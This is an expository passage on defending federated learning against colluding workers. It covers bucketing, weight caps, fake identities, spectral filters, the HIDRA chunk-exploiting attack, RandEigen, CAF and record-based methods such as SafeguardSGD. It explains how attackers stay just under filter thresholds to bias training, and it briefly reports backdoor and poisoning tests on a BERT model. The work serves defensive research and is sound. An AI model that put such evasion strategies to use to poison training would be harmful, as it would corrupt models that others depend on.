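Mixing didn't improve accuracy in every case. Against "A Little Is Enough", an attack that keeps malicious updates within the spread of the honest ones, the plain geometric median reached 92.0% and the mixed version 81.3%. Each accuracy is the highest from any of 800 training steps, which overstates how well every method would do in practice, because a real operator wouldn't know when to stop.

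Bucketing, an earlier method by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, shuffles the updates, divides them into groups of s and averages each group before applying the robust rule. If the honest updates in a bucket are independent, their average has 1/s of the variance of a single update. But one colluder can corrupt a whole bucket's average. With 20 workers, two of them colluders, and buckets of two, the colluders can control two of the ten buckets, which doubles their share from 10% to 20%. To keep the corrupted buckets below half, s must be less than n/(2f), where n is the number of workers and f is the number of colluders.

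Bucketing updates in pairs increases the median's worst-case bias when honest updates are normally distributed. With many workers, raising the colluders' share from 10% to 20% increases that bias from 0.14 to 0.32 times the spread. Pairing reduces the spread by only 29%, so the bias rises from 0.14σ to 0.23σ, where σ is the original spread. Bucketing is more useful when the honest updates are skewed or form separate groups, since averaging makes them more nearly normal. Allouah and colleagues add that the benefit depends on the shuffle, because an unlucky one can put similar updates together and leave the variance as high as before. Colluders can do the most damage in those rounds.

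### Declared weights and caps

Most of the limits above are based on how many workers collude. If the server weights workers by their number of training examples, the limits depend instead on the colluders' share of the total weight, which is how Pillutla and colleagues measure corruption.

The server usually has to trust each worker's claim about how many examples it holds. Suppose five of 100 workers collude, and each claims ten times as many examples as an honest worker has. They then hold 50/145 of the weight, or 34%, and the weighted median's worst-case bias on normal updates rises from 0.07σ to 0.72σ. If each claimed 19 times as many, they would hold half of the weight and could make the median take any value. Sampling workers in proportion to their claimed counts and then weighting them equally doesn't help, because the colluders would be chosen more often.

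Portnoy and colleagues proposed truncating the declared counts. If the server caps each count at twice the normal value, the five colluders hold 10/105 of the weight, or 9.5%, and the worst-case bias falls to 0.13σ.

Honest workers often hold very different amounts of data, so there may be no obvious normal count. The server can instead choose the largest cap at which the f heaviest workers together hold no more than a target share. Suppose 80 honest workers have 100 examples each, 15 have 500, and five colluders each claim 10,000. Without a cap, the colluders hold 76% of the weight. For a target of 10%, the cap U must satisfy

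5U / (8,000 + 20U) ≤ 0.1

which gives U = 266. No cap can bring the share below 5%, the colluders' fraction of the workers.

The cap also reduces the share of the honest weight held by workers with 500 examples from 48% to 33%. If their updates differ from those of the smaller workers by σ, the honest average moves by 0.15σ in every round, whether or not anyone is colluding. That is about as much as colluders with a tenth of the weight could move the median.

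Privacy protection can prevent the server from capping the weights that devices claim. The secure averaging protocol that Pillutla and colleagues define hides each device's update and weight from the server, so the protocol itself would have to enforce the cap.

### Fake identities

A cap on each worker's weight has little effect if one person can register many workers. A colluder whose claim of 1,000 examples is capped at 200 can register five workers with 200 each and recover the full weight. Equal weights have the same problem. If there are 20 honest workers, an adversary needs to register ten more to hold a third of the weight, or 20 to hold half.

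The registration that Karimireddy and colleagues suggest helps only if each new identity requires something in limited supply, such as a verified document, a deposit or real computing work. The designer can then estimate α from the adversary's budget. If an identity costs $500 and there are 100 honest workers, an adversary with $12,500 can buy 25 identities and hold 20% of the weight. Where operators can be identified, the server can also apply the cap to each operator's machines combined.

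### Shares that change from round to round

Even with honest weights and real identities, the colluders' share in a particular round can be higher than their share of all registered workers. One reason is that the filter discards honest updates. If it removes honest updates with a fraction h of the total weight and keeps all the colluders' updates, the colluders' share rises from α to α/(1 − h). Losing 5% of the weight this way raises a 20% share to only about 21%, but losing a whole honest group raises it much more. In the nine-worker example from Boudou and colleagues, three colluders get three honest workers excluded, which raises the colluders' share from a third to a half. A designer who runs several filters in sequence should recompute the share after each one.

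The other reason is that the server in federated learning usually picks a random cohort for each round, which may by chance contain a larger share of colluders than the full set of workers does. Pillutla and colleagues' convergence result therefore requires both a corruption level below one half and a large enough cohort.

Suppose 10% of a large population collude and each cohort has 20 workers. The average cohort contains two colluders, but 4.3% of rounds have at least five, or a quarter of the cohort. With five colluders, the large-sample formula gives a worst-case bias of about 1.3σ for a filter with a cut-off of 3, compared with 0.36σ with two. Colluders who can recognise such rounds, for instance by counting how many of them are in the cohort, can behave honestly until one comes up.

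A round with a majority of colluders is more dangerous, because no rule has any guarantee there. If 10% of the population colludes, colluders make up at least half of a 20-worker cohort in about one round in 140,000. If 20% colludes, this happens in one round in 390, or two or three times on average in a training run of 1,000 rounds. With a cohort of 50 and the same 20% colluding, it happens in about one round in 500,000.

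The designer should therefore choose the cut-off for a colluding share that cohorts rarely exceed. If 10% of the population collude, 99.8% of 20-worker cohorts have at most six colluders, so the filter should withstand a share of 30%. For cohorts of 100, the filter needs to withstand only 19% for the same confidence.

These effects can combine. For example, five of 100 registered workers might collude, each claiming the maximum weight of twice the normal count. At least three of them appear in 5.3% of cohorts of 20. Three colluders with double weight hold 6/23 of the cohort's weight, or 26%. If the filter removes honest updates that carry 5% of the cohort's weight, the colluders' share of the final average rises to 27%, more than five times their 5% share of the registered workers.

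## Filtering updates with many dimensions

The worst-case calculations so far treat each update as a single number. A real update has d coordinates, so the designer has to choose how to measure its distance from the centre. The filter can use the difference in each coordinate separately, the length of the whole difference vector, or the difference along one direction picked from the data. When d is large, this choice affects the bias far more than the cut-off does.

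As a running example, suppose that honest updates are normally distributed, with standard deviation σ in each of 10,000 independent coordinates, and that colluders hold a fifth of the weight. Figures without a named source are original calculations.

### One coordinate at a time

The simplest approach runs the one-number filter d times. With a cut-off of 3, the colluders can shift each coordinate by 0.89σ. Shifts in different coordinates combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so the total is

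bias = 0.89σ × √d

This is 89σ for 10,000 coordinates and about 28,000σ for a billion. Outputting the median of each coordinate lowers the 89σ to 32σ, but the bias still grows with √d. In *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023) call rules with this growth weak aggregators. They call a rule strong if the bound on its bias doesn't depend on d.

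Sampling noise also grows with √d. In this example, the average of 100 honest updates is typically 10σ from the true mean. The noise is only 0.1σ along any one direction fixed in advance. It also points in a new random direction each round, so it mostly cancels out over many rounds, whereas colluders can push the same way every time.

### Distance from the centre

Colluders who push every coordinate to its limit are easy to catch by measuring the whole update's distance from the honest mean. Each of their values lies 4.47σ from the mean, so the update as a whole is 447σ away. An honest update's squared distance is a sum of 10,000 squared deviations that average σ² each, so its distance is about σ√d, or 100σ. The standard deviation of this distance is only 0.7σ, so almost all honest updates lie between 98σ and 102σ from the mean.

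A filter based on distance therefore removes anything at 447σ. The colluders can move to 100σ instead, all in the same direction. The filter then accepts them, and they shift the average by 0.2 × 100σ = 20σ. If they spread the shift evenly over the coordinates, each value is only 1σ from the mean, so a per-coordinate filter accepts them too.

Data and Diggavi (2020) describe this weakness in *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data* and conclude that a filter has to judge updates collectively because examining them one by one isn't enough.

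The colluders can do slightly better if the server measures distance from the geometric median, because they can move that too. Honest updates are nearly at right angles to the colluders' direction. If the geometric median moves a distance t along it, each honest update pulls back with a force of t/√(dσ² + t²), and each colluder pulls outwards with a force of 1. The forces balance at

t = σ√d × α/√(1 − 2α)

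or 26σ in the example. Colluders 129σ from the honest mean are then exactly as far from the geometric median as the honest workers are, and the average of all the updates also shifts by 26σ.

### The direction of greatest variance

The colluders' updates are identical, while two honest updates are typically 141σ apart. A filter can detect this agreement by projecting each update onto a direction, which keeps only the part of the update along that direction and gives one number per worker.

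Along the colluders' shared direction, the honest values scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of σ, and the colluders all sit at 100σ. The variance of the whole set is

0.8σ² + 0.2 × 0.8 × (100σ)² ≈ 1,600σ²

With very many workers, the variance in any direction at right angles to this one is less than σ².

The server doesn't know the colluders' direction in advance, but it can look for the direction in which the updates vary most. It computes the covariance matrix, a d × d table of how each pair of coordinates varies together. The matrix's leading eigenvector is that direction, and the corresponding eigenvalue is the variance along it. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) proves that, in a case where the colluders all send the same vector and honest updates contain random privacy noise, the leading eigenvector lines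 up overwhelmingly with the colluders' axis.

An update's spectral residual is its distance from the mean along the leading eigenvector.

### The filtering loop

*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) sets out the basic procedure, which later authors have varied in its details:

1. Compute the weighted mean and covariance matrix of the updates.
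2. Find the largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector.
3. If the eigenvalue is below a threshold, output the mean and stop.
4. Otherwise, score each update by its squared distance from the mean along the eigenvector.
5. Remove or down-weight the updates with high scores, and return to step 1.

In the version Choudhary and colleagues describe, the fifth step multiplies each weight by 1 − score/(largest score), so every pass reduces at least one update's weight to zero. In the example, the colluders have pulled the mean 20σ towards themselves and are 80σ from it. They each score 6,400σ², so they all lose their entire weight in the first pass. Honest updates score around 400σ² and keep about 94% of their weight. On the second pass, only honest variance remains and the loop stops.

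The filter examines only one direction at a time, so colluders who split among several perpendicular directions can survive the first pass. The server therefore has to find a new eigenvector after each removal. Lee and colleagues criticise an earlier method, DnC, for considering only hostile updates that align with the dominant eigenvector, because an adaptive attacker can avoid that direction.

The threshold has to be well above the honest variance. If the colluders are only slightly separated from the honest workers, honest updates account for most of the total score, and a pass removes more honest weight than hostile weight. When colluders hold a fifth of the weight and place it all at a single point, this happens whenever the variance along the eigenvector is below 2.1σ². According to Choudhary and colleagues, earlier researchers set the threshold between √20 (about 4.5) and 9 times the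 largest honest variance.

The same approach works for other arrangements of colluders. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) gives a filter that requires only that the honest updates be stable, meaning that removing a small fraction of them does not change their mean or variance much in any direction. The filter needs no assumption about the tails of the honest distribution.

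### Why the bias doesn't depend on d

Suppose a share α of the weight shifts the average by b in some direction. The colluders must then lie about b/α from the honest mean in that direction, and they add roughly

α × (b/α)² = b²/α

to the variance. A few workers can therefore cause a large shift only by adding a very large variance. If the filter ensures that no direction has a variance above τσ², the shift is at most about √(ατ) × σ.

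This argument does not depend on the number of coordinates, because the shift lies along a single direction and the largest eigenvalue limits the variance in every direction. A per-coordinate filter applies limits only along the d coordinate axes, so the small shifts it allows along each axis can add up.

The filter may also remove honest updates, but that causes a bias of the same order. If it removes a share h of the honest weight, the honest average moves by at most σ√(h/(1 − h)), which is 0.5σ when h is one fifth.

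For colluders who stay exactly at the threshold, so that the filter removes nothing, the bias follows directly. If they all lie a distance z from the honest mean, the total variance in that direction is (1 − α)σ² + α(1 − α)z². Setting this equal to τσ², solving for z and multiplying by α gives

bias = σ × √(α(τ − 1 + α) / (1 − α))

With α = 0.2 and τ = √20, the colluders can sit 4.8σ from the honest mean and cause a bias of 0.96σ. Spreading out along the line would not help them, because it would increase the variance without moving the average. A threshold of 9σ² would allow a bias of 1.43σ.

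Smaller groups of colluders can place their updates farther out. A group with 1% of the weight can place them 19σ away, although the resulting bias is only 0.19σ. A bias of order √α is unavoidable if the designer knows only the variance of the honest updates. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) states that for distributions with thin tails and a known covariance, removing a share α moves the mean by an amount of order α√log(1/α), which is much smaller than √α when α is small. A designer who knows that the honest updates have these properties can use a tighter threshold.

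When each update is a single number, the spectral filter is no better than the filter based on the median and MAD, which allows a bias of 0.89σ at a cut-off of 3. The spectral filter is better only as the number of dimensions, d, grows.

### When there are fewer workers than coordinates

The figure of 0.96σ assumes enough workers to measure the variance accurately in every direction. With 100 workers and 10,000 coordinates, the server can't do that. A small set of points in a high-dimensional space always looks stretched in some direction by chance. For n honest normal updates, the largest eigenvalue is about

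σ² × (1 + √(d/n))²

which is 121σ² here, although the true variance is σ² in every direction. A threshold of 4.5σ² would make the filter attack honest workers. Raising it to √20 times 121σ² protects them, but the bias that colluders can cause is then 0.96 × 11σ, or about 10.5σ.

| Filter | Bias at α = 0.2, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Per coordinate, cut-off of 3 | 89σ |
| Distance from the geometric median | 26σ |
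| Distance from the true honest mean | 20σ |
| Spectral, 100 workers | 10.5σ |
| Spectral, very many workers | 0.96σ |

With 100 workers, the spectral filter still leaves half as much bias as the best distance filter, but much of the effect of dimension remains. This effect is not visible in published guarantees because they measure the bias in units of the largest spread among the honest updates received, which grows with √(d/n). Data and Diggavi state the dependence explicitly, with a factor of about 1 + d/n in their bound on the honest variance in any direction.

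Data and Diggavi recommend larger batches to reduce σ, since adding workers in proportion to d isn't practical. Heterogeneity adds a separate term to their limit, and larger batches don't reduce that term. Their method tolerates colluders up to a quarter of the workers.

Real updates may also be easier to handle than the example, because their variance can be concentrated in relatively few directions. The difficulty then depends roughly on the total variance divided by the largest variance in any one direction. In the example this ratio equals d, which is the worst case.

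### Filtering without a known variance

A fixed threshold, like a scale fixed in advance, requires the server to know the honest variance. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025) remove this requirement in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*. Their filter, CAF, keeps down-weighting updates until the total weight falls below n − 2f, where f is the assumed number of colluders among n workers. It records the weighted average and the largest eigenvalue at each pass, then outputs the average from the pass where that eigenvalue was smallest.

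The squared bias of CAF is at most κ times the largest honest eigenvalue, where

κ = 6f/(n − f) × (1 + f/(n − 2f))²

If a fifth of the workers collude, CAF's κ is 2.67, which happens to equal the proven value for the trimmed mean. But the trimmed mean's κ multiplies the total variance over all coordinates, while CAF's multiplies only the variance in the direction where it is largest. For 10,000 coordinates and very many workers, the guaranteed limit is 163σ for the trimmed mean and 1.63σ for CAF. CAF's limit also shrinks with √α, to 0.25σ when 1% of the workers collude.

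*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) notes that the usual definition of robustness, based on total variance, hides how a rule depends on the dimension d. Replacing the total variance with the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix may improve a guarantee by a factor of √d.

Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan tested CAF on a network with 431,080 parameters, with random noise added to protect privacy. Ten workers were honest and five trained on flipped labels. On MNIST, CAF reached about 90% accuracy, almost the same as without an attack. The coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean and geometric median barely exceeded 50% at best. A spectral filter can therefore be useful with only 15 workers, at least against attackers who aren't trying to evade it.

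### HIDRA and the cost of splitting updates

The covariance matrix of a network with 320,000 parameters has about 100 billion entries. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that a single processor core needs about 150 seconds to find the leading eigenvector for just 10,000 coordinates, and the time grows with the cube of the number of coordinates. To keep the calculation manageable, implementers have split each update into chunks of, say, 1,000 coordinates, filtered each chunk separately and joined the results.

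Choudhary and colleagues designed an attack, HIDRA, that exploits this shortcut. In each chunk, the colluders find the honest workers' mean and all send the same vector, shifted from that mean towards zero and often past it. They choose the distance so that the chunk's variance stays just below the threshold and no filtering is triggered. The average therefore moves towards zero or past it, and the model learns little or nothing.

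The distance formula keeps the bias slightly below the level that would reach the threshold. At α = 0.2 and a threshold of √20σ², it produces a bias of 0.91σ per chunk, while 0.96σ would reach the threshold exactly. Biases in different chunks are perpendicular, so the total bias over c chunks is √c times that of one chunk. The networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, each had about 320 chunks, which multiplied the bias by about 18. The network for CIFAR-10 had about 1,700, which multiplied it by about 41. Measurements at a sample training round matched the predicted growth almost exactly.

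In the experiments, 20 of the 100 workers colluded. The table gives the loss of accuracy against the standard spectral filter. In the second version of the attack, the colluders knew only the honest updates they had computed themselves.

| Dataset | Colluders know all honest updates | Colluders know only their own |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87 points | 86 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70 points | 65 points |
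| CIFAR-10 | 62 points | 26 points |

Choudhary and colleagues report several cases in which accuracy dropped from over 80% to below 10%. Earlier attacks lowered accuracy by less than 5 points in the same setting. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 94% to 7%, which is worse than random guessing among ten digits. Even with only 5% of the workers colluding, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell by 74%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by just over 20% when 10% of the workers colluded.

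Part of the damage probably came from the defence using one threshold for every chunk, based on an upper limit on the honest variance across all of them. In a chunk with a tenth of that variance, colluders could raise the variance to 45 times the honest level before the filter reacted. Choudhary and colleagues correctly point out that a separate threshold for each chunk wouldn't change the growth with √c. It could still make the total bias considerably smaller.

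They also argue that the computational problem is fundamental. They construct sets of updates for which a strong aggregator's output quickly yields the approximate direction of greatest variance. A fast, strong aggregator would therefore also find that direction quickly, and they know of no general method for doing so faster than d³ time.

But a footnote in the same paper gives a running time of about n²d for approximate methods. With 100 workers and 320,000 coordinates, this is about one ten-millionth of d³. This is possible because 100 updates span at most 100 dimensions, so the server can compute a 100 × 100 table of inner products between centred updates, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the full covariance matrix, apart from a scale factor. Data and Diggavi had already used a similar shortcut in 2020, with a running time that grows only linearly in d when there are few workers.

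HIDRA is therefore strong evidence against splitting updates into chunks, but a server with a few hundred workers doesn't have to split them. Without chunks, its guarantee is still weaker because it has fewer workers than coordinates.

### RandEigen

Lee and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on HIDRA, responded with a filter called RandEigen. It does not split updates into chunks and needs no estimate of the variance of honest updates.

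1. Compress each update by multiplying it by a random matrix. A network with 2¹⁸ parameters (about 262,000) needs about 1,250 numbers per worker, and one with a billion needs about 2,070. The compression usually preserves the distances between updates to within 10%.
2. Find the leading eigenvector of the compressed updates by power iteration. This method starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the covariance matrix, which stretches it most in the direction of greatest variance. About 40 multiplications are enough for a network of 2¹⁸ parameters.
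3. Measure each worker's distance from the mean along this direction, and remove the worker with a probability equal to that distance divided by the largest one. The farthest worker always goes.
4. Repeat until the largest eigenvalue changes by less than one part in 100,000 between passes. The loop also stops after 2αn passes, or when no more than (1 − 5α)n workers remain.
5. Average the original, uncompressed updates of the remaining workers.

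Compression doesn't hide the colluders' agreement, because multiplying identical updates by the same matrix gives identical results. The convergence test replaces the threshold. Lee and colleagues reason that the largest eigenvalue keeps falling while the filter removes outliers, then levels off as it approaches the variance of the honest updates.

With 100 workers, a fifth of them hostile, RandEigen took about 2.4 seconds per training step on the image tasks, compared with about 37 seconds for the standard filter using chunks of 1,000 coordinates. The speedup grows with chunk size and exceeds a factor of 300 at about 9,000 coordinates.

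| Accuracy under HIDRA, α = 0.2 | RandEigen | Standard filter in chunks | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 76.8% | 10.1% | 8.8% |
| Sentiment analysis with BERT | 92.7% | 43.7% | 44.8% |

Lee and colleagues used 20 workers to train BERT, a language model with about 134 million parameters. RandEigen also stopped several backdoor and targeted attacks. In one targeted attack, the attackers' success rate was 10% against RandEigen, 30% against the standard filter and 100% without a defence. When nobody attacked, RandEigen reduced accuracy by less than 2 points. The defence worked when up to 33% of workers colluded. Above that share, either accuracy dropped sharply or the attackers succeeded as often as they would have without a defence.

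These results show that RandEigen defeats HIDRA, but HIDRA was built to exploit chunks and a fixed threshold, neither of which RandEigen uses. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the version of HIDRA they tested overfits to sharp thresholds. As of October 2026, no attack designed around RandEigen's rules appears to have been published, so its resistance to colluders who know those rules remains largely untested.

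### How much RandEigen guarantees

The proof requires α to be below 1/12, or about 8%, although the main tests used 20%. Within that range, the expected bias is at most β times the largest honest spread, where

β = √20 × (2/α + 2)

This is 116 at α = 1/12, 188 at α = 0.05 and 903 at α = 0.01. The guarantee gets worse as the number of colluders falls, which can't reflect how the filter behaves. Lee and colleagues treat α as a constant and call the bound near-optimal because it doesn't contain d.

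CAF's proven limit is 0.81 times the largest honest spread at α = 1/12 and 0.25 times at α = 1%. Even the coordinate-wise median can have a better guarantee than RandEigen. In a network with 2¹⁸ parameters and independent normal updates, 5% of workers can shift the median by at most 34σ. This limit exceeds RandEigen's 188σ only when the network has more than about 8 million parameters.

The proof that compression preserves the filter's decisions also gives a weak guarantee for small networks. It shows that, with probability at least 1 − 8/d^0.225, compression changes a worker's removal probability by less than about 0.11. This lower bound is only 52% for d = 2¹⁸ parameters, and it is 88% for BERT. The experiments suggest that compression works much better than this.

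In practice, the stopping rule can also let the filter keep running when nobody attacks. Suppose 100 honest workers send normally distributed updates. Their average distance along the chosen direction is 0.8 standard deviations and the largest is about 2.75, so the first pass removes about 29 workers. Removing that many will almost certainly change the largest eigenvalue by more than one part in 100,000, so the convergence test won't stop the loop.

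If the designer sets α to 0.05, the loop stops anyway, because fewer than 75 workers remain. But the minimum number of workers, (1 − 5α)n, falls to zero at α = 0.2. The printed rules then allow up to 40 passes and don't prevent the filter from discarding most of the honest workers. The accuracy in the tests suggests that enough useful updates survived, but someone deploying RandEigen should log how many workers remain after each pass and set a higher minimum. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025), which uses RandEigen as its aggregator, describes the convergence test as a heuristic.

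The claim that RandEigen is the first strong aggregator whose running time is nearly proportional to nd also needs qualification, because Choudhary and colleagues had already cited two such algorithms. They considered one impractical because it relies on an optimisation solver that doesn't exist for large d, and its running time contains a factor of 1/α⁶, or 15,625 at α = 0.2. The other requires knowing how many directions the colluders have corrupted. CAF also has a fast version, with running time proportional to fnd log d. The extra factor of f makes little difference with five colluders but slows it considerably with thousands.

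CAF is therefore a good alternative for a designer with at most a few hundred workers, because it has a far tighter guarantee and needs no variance estimate. RandEigen is more attractive when there are so many workers that CAF's extra factor of f requires too much computation.

Lee and colleagues also say that attackers might shift each update only slightly and still reach their goal over the whole of training. This limit applies to every filter that bounds the bias within a single round.

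## Using the record of many rounds

A filter that checks each round separately never catches colluders who stay just inside the cut-off, so they can push in the same direction every round. A server that keeps a record of each worker's updates can detect this, because honest workers' errors mostly cancel over many rounds while a steady push adds up.

### Adding up the residuals

Suppose colluders hold a tenth of the weight and the server knows the true centre and the spread, σ, of the honest updates. With a cut-off of 3σ, the colluders can shift the average by 0.3σ per round in a direction they choose. Over 10,000 rounds, these shifts add up to 3,000σ.

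Suppose the server also adds up each worker's residuals, keeping their signs. If honest errors are independent from round to round, an honest worker's total after T rounds has a standard deviation of σ√T, or 100σ here. The server removes any worker whose total exceeds 4σ√T, or 400σ. Each colluder can then contribute at most 400σ, and a tenth of that reaches the average, so the total shift is at most 40σ, 75 times less than before. Random errors in the average of 90 honest workers would add up to about 10σ over the same run.

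The limit rarely removes an honest worker. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance that any of 90 honest workers exceeds 400σ at some point in the run is about 1%.

Colluders can use up their allowance at any time. They could push by 0.04σ in every round or by 3σ in each of 133 rounds, perhaps the last 133. The server therefore still needs the single-round cut-off to limit how far they can push in each round.

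The gain also depends on how often each worker takes part. If 1,000 of a million phones take part in each round, a phone appears about ten times in 10,000 rounds. The cumulative limit is then 12.6σ per phone, compared with 30σ under a per-round cut-off of 3σ, so the record reduces the colluders' total by a factor of only 2.4.

Heterogeneity is a more serious problem. If one honest worker's data consistently differ from everyone else's, the resulting residuals accumulate just as a steady push does. If they average 0.05σ, their total reaches about 500σ after 10,000 rounds, and the server removes the worker. The proofs for the three record-based methods below, ByzantineSGD, SafeguardSGD and DynaBRO, avoid this problem by assuming that all honest workers draw their data from the same distribution.

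### ByzantineSGD

*Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) turned the idea into a training algorithm, ByzantineSGD, with a proof. The algorithm is for convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and have no false low points. It assumes that every honest gradient is within a distance V of the true gradient, and it keeps the model within a distance D of its starting point. The limits also contain C = log(16mT/p), where m is the number of workers and p is the accepted probability of failure.

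In each round, the server does the following:

1. It adds each worker's new gradient to that worker's running sum, B, which is a vector.
2. It takes the inner product of the new gradient with the model's displacement from its starting point, and adds the result to a second running sum, A, which is a single number.
3. It finds the median of the A values. Vectors have no natural order, so as a reference for the B values it picks any worker whose B has more than half of all the workers' B values within 4V√(TC). It picks a reference for the current gradients in the same way, using a distance of 2V.
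4. It permanently removes any worker whose A is more than 4DV√(TC) from the median, whose B is more than 4V√(TC) from its reference, or whose current gradient is more than 4V from its reference.
5. It adds up the remaining workers' gradients, divides by m and takes a step.

B alone would miss some attacks. Colluders could push the model right whenever it is to the right of its starting point, and left whenever it is to the left. These pushes can cancel in B, but they all have the same sign in A.

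The two sums together cover all the harm a colluder can do. Let e be the error in its gradient in a given round, x the current model, x₁ the starting point and x* the best model. The harm depends on the inner product of e with x − x*. The server doesn't know x*, but the displacement can be split at the starting point:

Σ e·(x − x*) = Σ e·(x − x₁) + (Σ e)·(x₁ − x*)

The first term on the right is the colluder's error in A. The second is its error in B times a fixed displacement of length at most D.

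A colluder who is never caught must keep A within 4DV√(TC) of the median, which is itself within 2DV√(TC) of the correct value. Its error in A is therefore at most 6DV√(TC). The same reasoning limits its error in B to 10V√(TC), so the total harm is at most 16DV√(TC). Averaged over all workers and rounds, the colluders' contribution is at most

16αDV√(C/T)

This shrinks towards zero as training continues, even if the server never identifies a single colluder.

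The printed limit on B is too tight for the step of the proof meant to show that the server never removes an honest worker. The reference can be a colluder's B that lies 4V√(TC) from the nearest honest one, and two honest values can differ by another 4V√(TC), so an honest worker's B could be 8V√(TC) from the reference. Doubling the limit fixes the step and raises the constant in the bound from 16 to 20.

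The constants in the proof are also much larger than those in the simple calculation. For 100 workers, 10,000 rounds and p = 1%, the printed limit on B is about 18V√T. V is the largest error an honest worker can make, so it is usually well above the standard deviation.

### The price in rounds

Let ε be the target error, the gap between the loss reached and the lowest possible loss. Apart from constants and logarithms, Alistarh and colleagues need

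T = 1/ε + 1/(ε²m) + α²/ε²

rounds. The first two terms are what ordinary averaging needs when every worker is honest. The second comes from noise and falls as workers are added. The third is the price of the colluders, and it depends only on their share.

The noise term and the colluders' term are equal when the colluding share α is 1/√m, which is 10% for 100 workers. Below that share, colluders less than double the noise-related part of the training time. If 20 of 100 workers collude, that part is five times as long as with none.

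Adding workers beyond 1/α² hardly speeds up training. When a tenth of the workers collude, going from 100 to 10,000 workers only about halves the sum of the two terms.

Alistarh and colleagues also proved that, for α below 0.1, any algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/(ε²m) + α²/ε² rounds. The proof uses two linear losses with small slopes of opposite sign. Each worker's record is then a list of T noisy slopes, and colluders can invent records that make the two cases indistinguishable unless T is large enough.

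The earlier argument about two worlds with identical updates also applies to a whole run. With normal errors and α = 0.1, a bias of up to 0.14σ is unavoidable in a single round. Over 10,000 rounds, honest workers' totals have a spread of 100σ, so the unavoidable shift in totals is 14σ. The simple limit of 4σ√T allows a shift of 40σ, about three times as much.

A server could avoid keeping records by having each worker average many gradients before sending anything. Alistarh and colleagues estimate that this takes about 1/ε² gradients per round over at least 1/ε rounds, or 1/ε³ in total. For ε = 0.01, that is a million gradients per worker. The formula for their own method gives about 300 with 100 workers and α = 0.1. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms, but these are unlikely to reverse such a large difference.

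### SafeguardSGD

In *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) ran ByzantineSGD on a neural network, whose loss is not convex, and found that a simple attack defeated it. Depending on the run, the algorithm removed most of the honest workers, diverged or converged to a very poor model.

Their replacement, SafeguardSGD, drops the sum A and keeps two running sums of each worker's gradients, one over a short window of rounds and one over a longer window. For each window, the server picks a reference as ByzantineSGD does and removes any worker whose sum is more than twice that window's threshold from the reference. The thresholds grow with the square root of the window length. Each sum restarts when its window ends.

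In the proof, the short window ensures that the loss falls while the gradient is large, and the long window ensures that the model moves away from saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. A single window is enough just to reach a point with a small gradient. The number of rounds is then proportional to (α² + 1/m)/ε⁴, where ε now stands for the length of the remaining gradient. The colluders' term, α², and the noise term, 1/m, are again equal at α = 1/√m.

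A longer window lets the server detect a smaller push. Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested "A Little Is Enough" with a shift of only 0.3 standard deviations, which is too small for any reasonable single-round cut-off to detect. If the shift is in the same direction every round, it adds up to four standard deviations of an honest worker's total after about 180 rounds.

In the experiment, ten workers, four of them hostile, trained a small image-recognition network on CIFAR-10. Training with only the honest workers gave 91.7% accuracy. The table compares the two-window version with the median, the geometric median, Krum and Zeno, which tests updates on a few samples of data.

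| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Median | Best of the other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A Little Is Enough" | 91.8% | 21.4% | 33.4% |
| Reversed gradients | 92.1% | 22.0% | 70.9% |
| Flipped labels | 92.4% | 31.9% | 91.7% |
| Gradients 1,000 steps old | 91.4% | 29.4% | 79.3% |
| Reversed gradients × 0.6 | 89.3% | 21.4% | 74.5% |
| Reversed gradients × 0.7 | 92.1% | 21.6% | 33.4% |

Krum can't tolerate four hostile workers among ten, so Allen-Zhu and colleagues also ran it with three, and two of the best results in the last column come from those easier runs.

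SafeguardSGD caught all the colluders under the first two attacks. It caught none under flipped labels or old gradients, but those updates did no damage. The last two attacks were designed for this filter. At a factor of 0.6, the colluders stayed below the thresholds, so the server never caught them. At 0.7, it caught from none to all four of them, depending on the run.

The attack did little damage at 0.6 strength because six honest gradients and four reversed ones still average to 36% of the true gradient. The model therefore moves in the right direction, but more slowly. The same attack did more harm on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, where accuracy was 60%, compared with 68% under "A Little Is Enough".

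Allen-Zhu and colleagues set the thresholds by running the task on a worker they knew to be honest. An operator who accepts updates from strangers may have to supply such a worker.

Storing the record also takes memory. With 100 workers and a billion parameters of four bytes each, keeping one running sum per worker takes 400 gigabytes, and SafeguardSGD keeps two sums per worker. The random compression used in RandEigen could reduce each sum to about 2,000 numbers, since adding compressed updates gives the same result as compressing their sum. The colluders must not learn the compression matrix, or they could push in directions that the compression removes.

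### Why a rule without memory fails

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the weakness of single-round filters has no fix within a single round. Their result covers any method whose output stays the same if someone reshuffles the workers' names in every round. This includes the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median, because they never use the names. For each such method, there is a simple convex problem on which the remaining error is at least on the order of

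ασ²/μ

where μ measures how steeply the loss curves. The error doesn't shrink however long training lasts, and it grows without limit as the loss becomes flatter.

A short calculation gives the same expression. If colluders can shift the average by about √α × σ in every round, training settles where the true gradient balances that shift. For a loss of μx²/2, that point is √α × σ/μ from the minimum, and the excess loss there is ασ²/(2μ).

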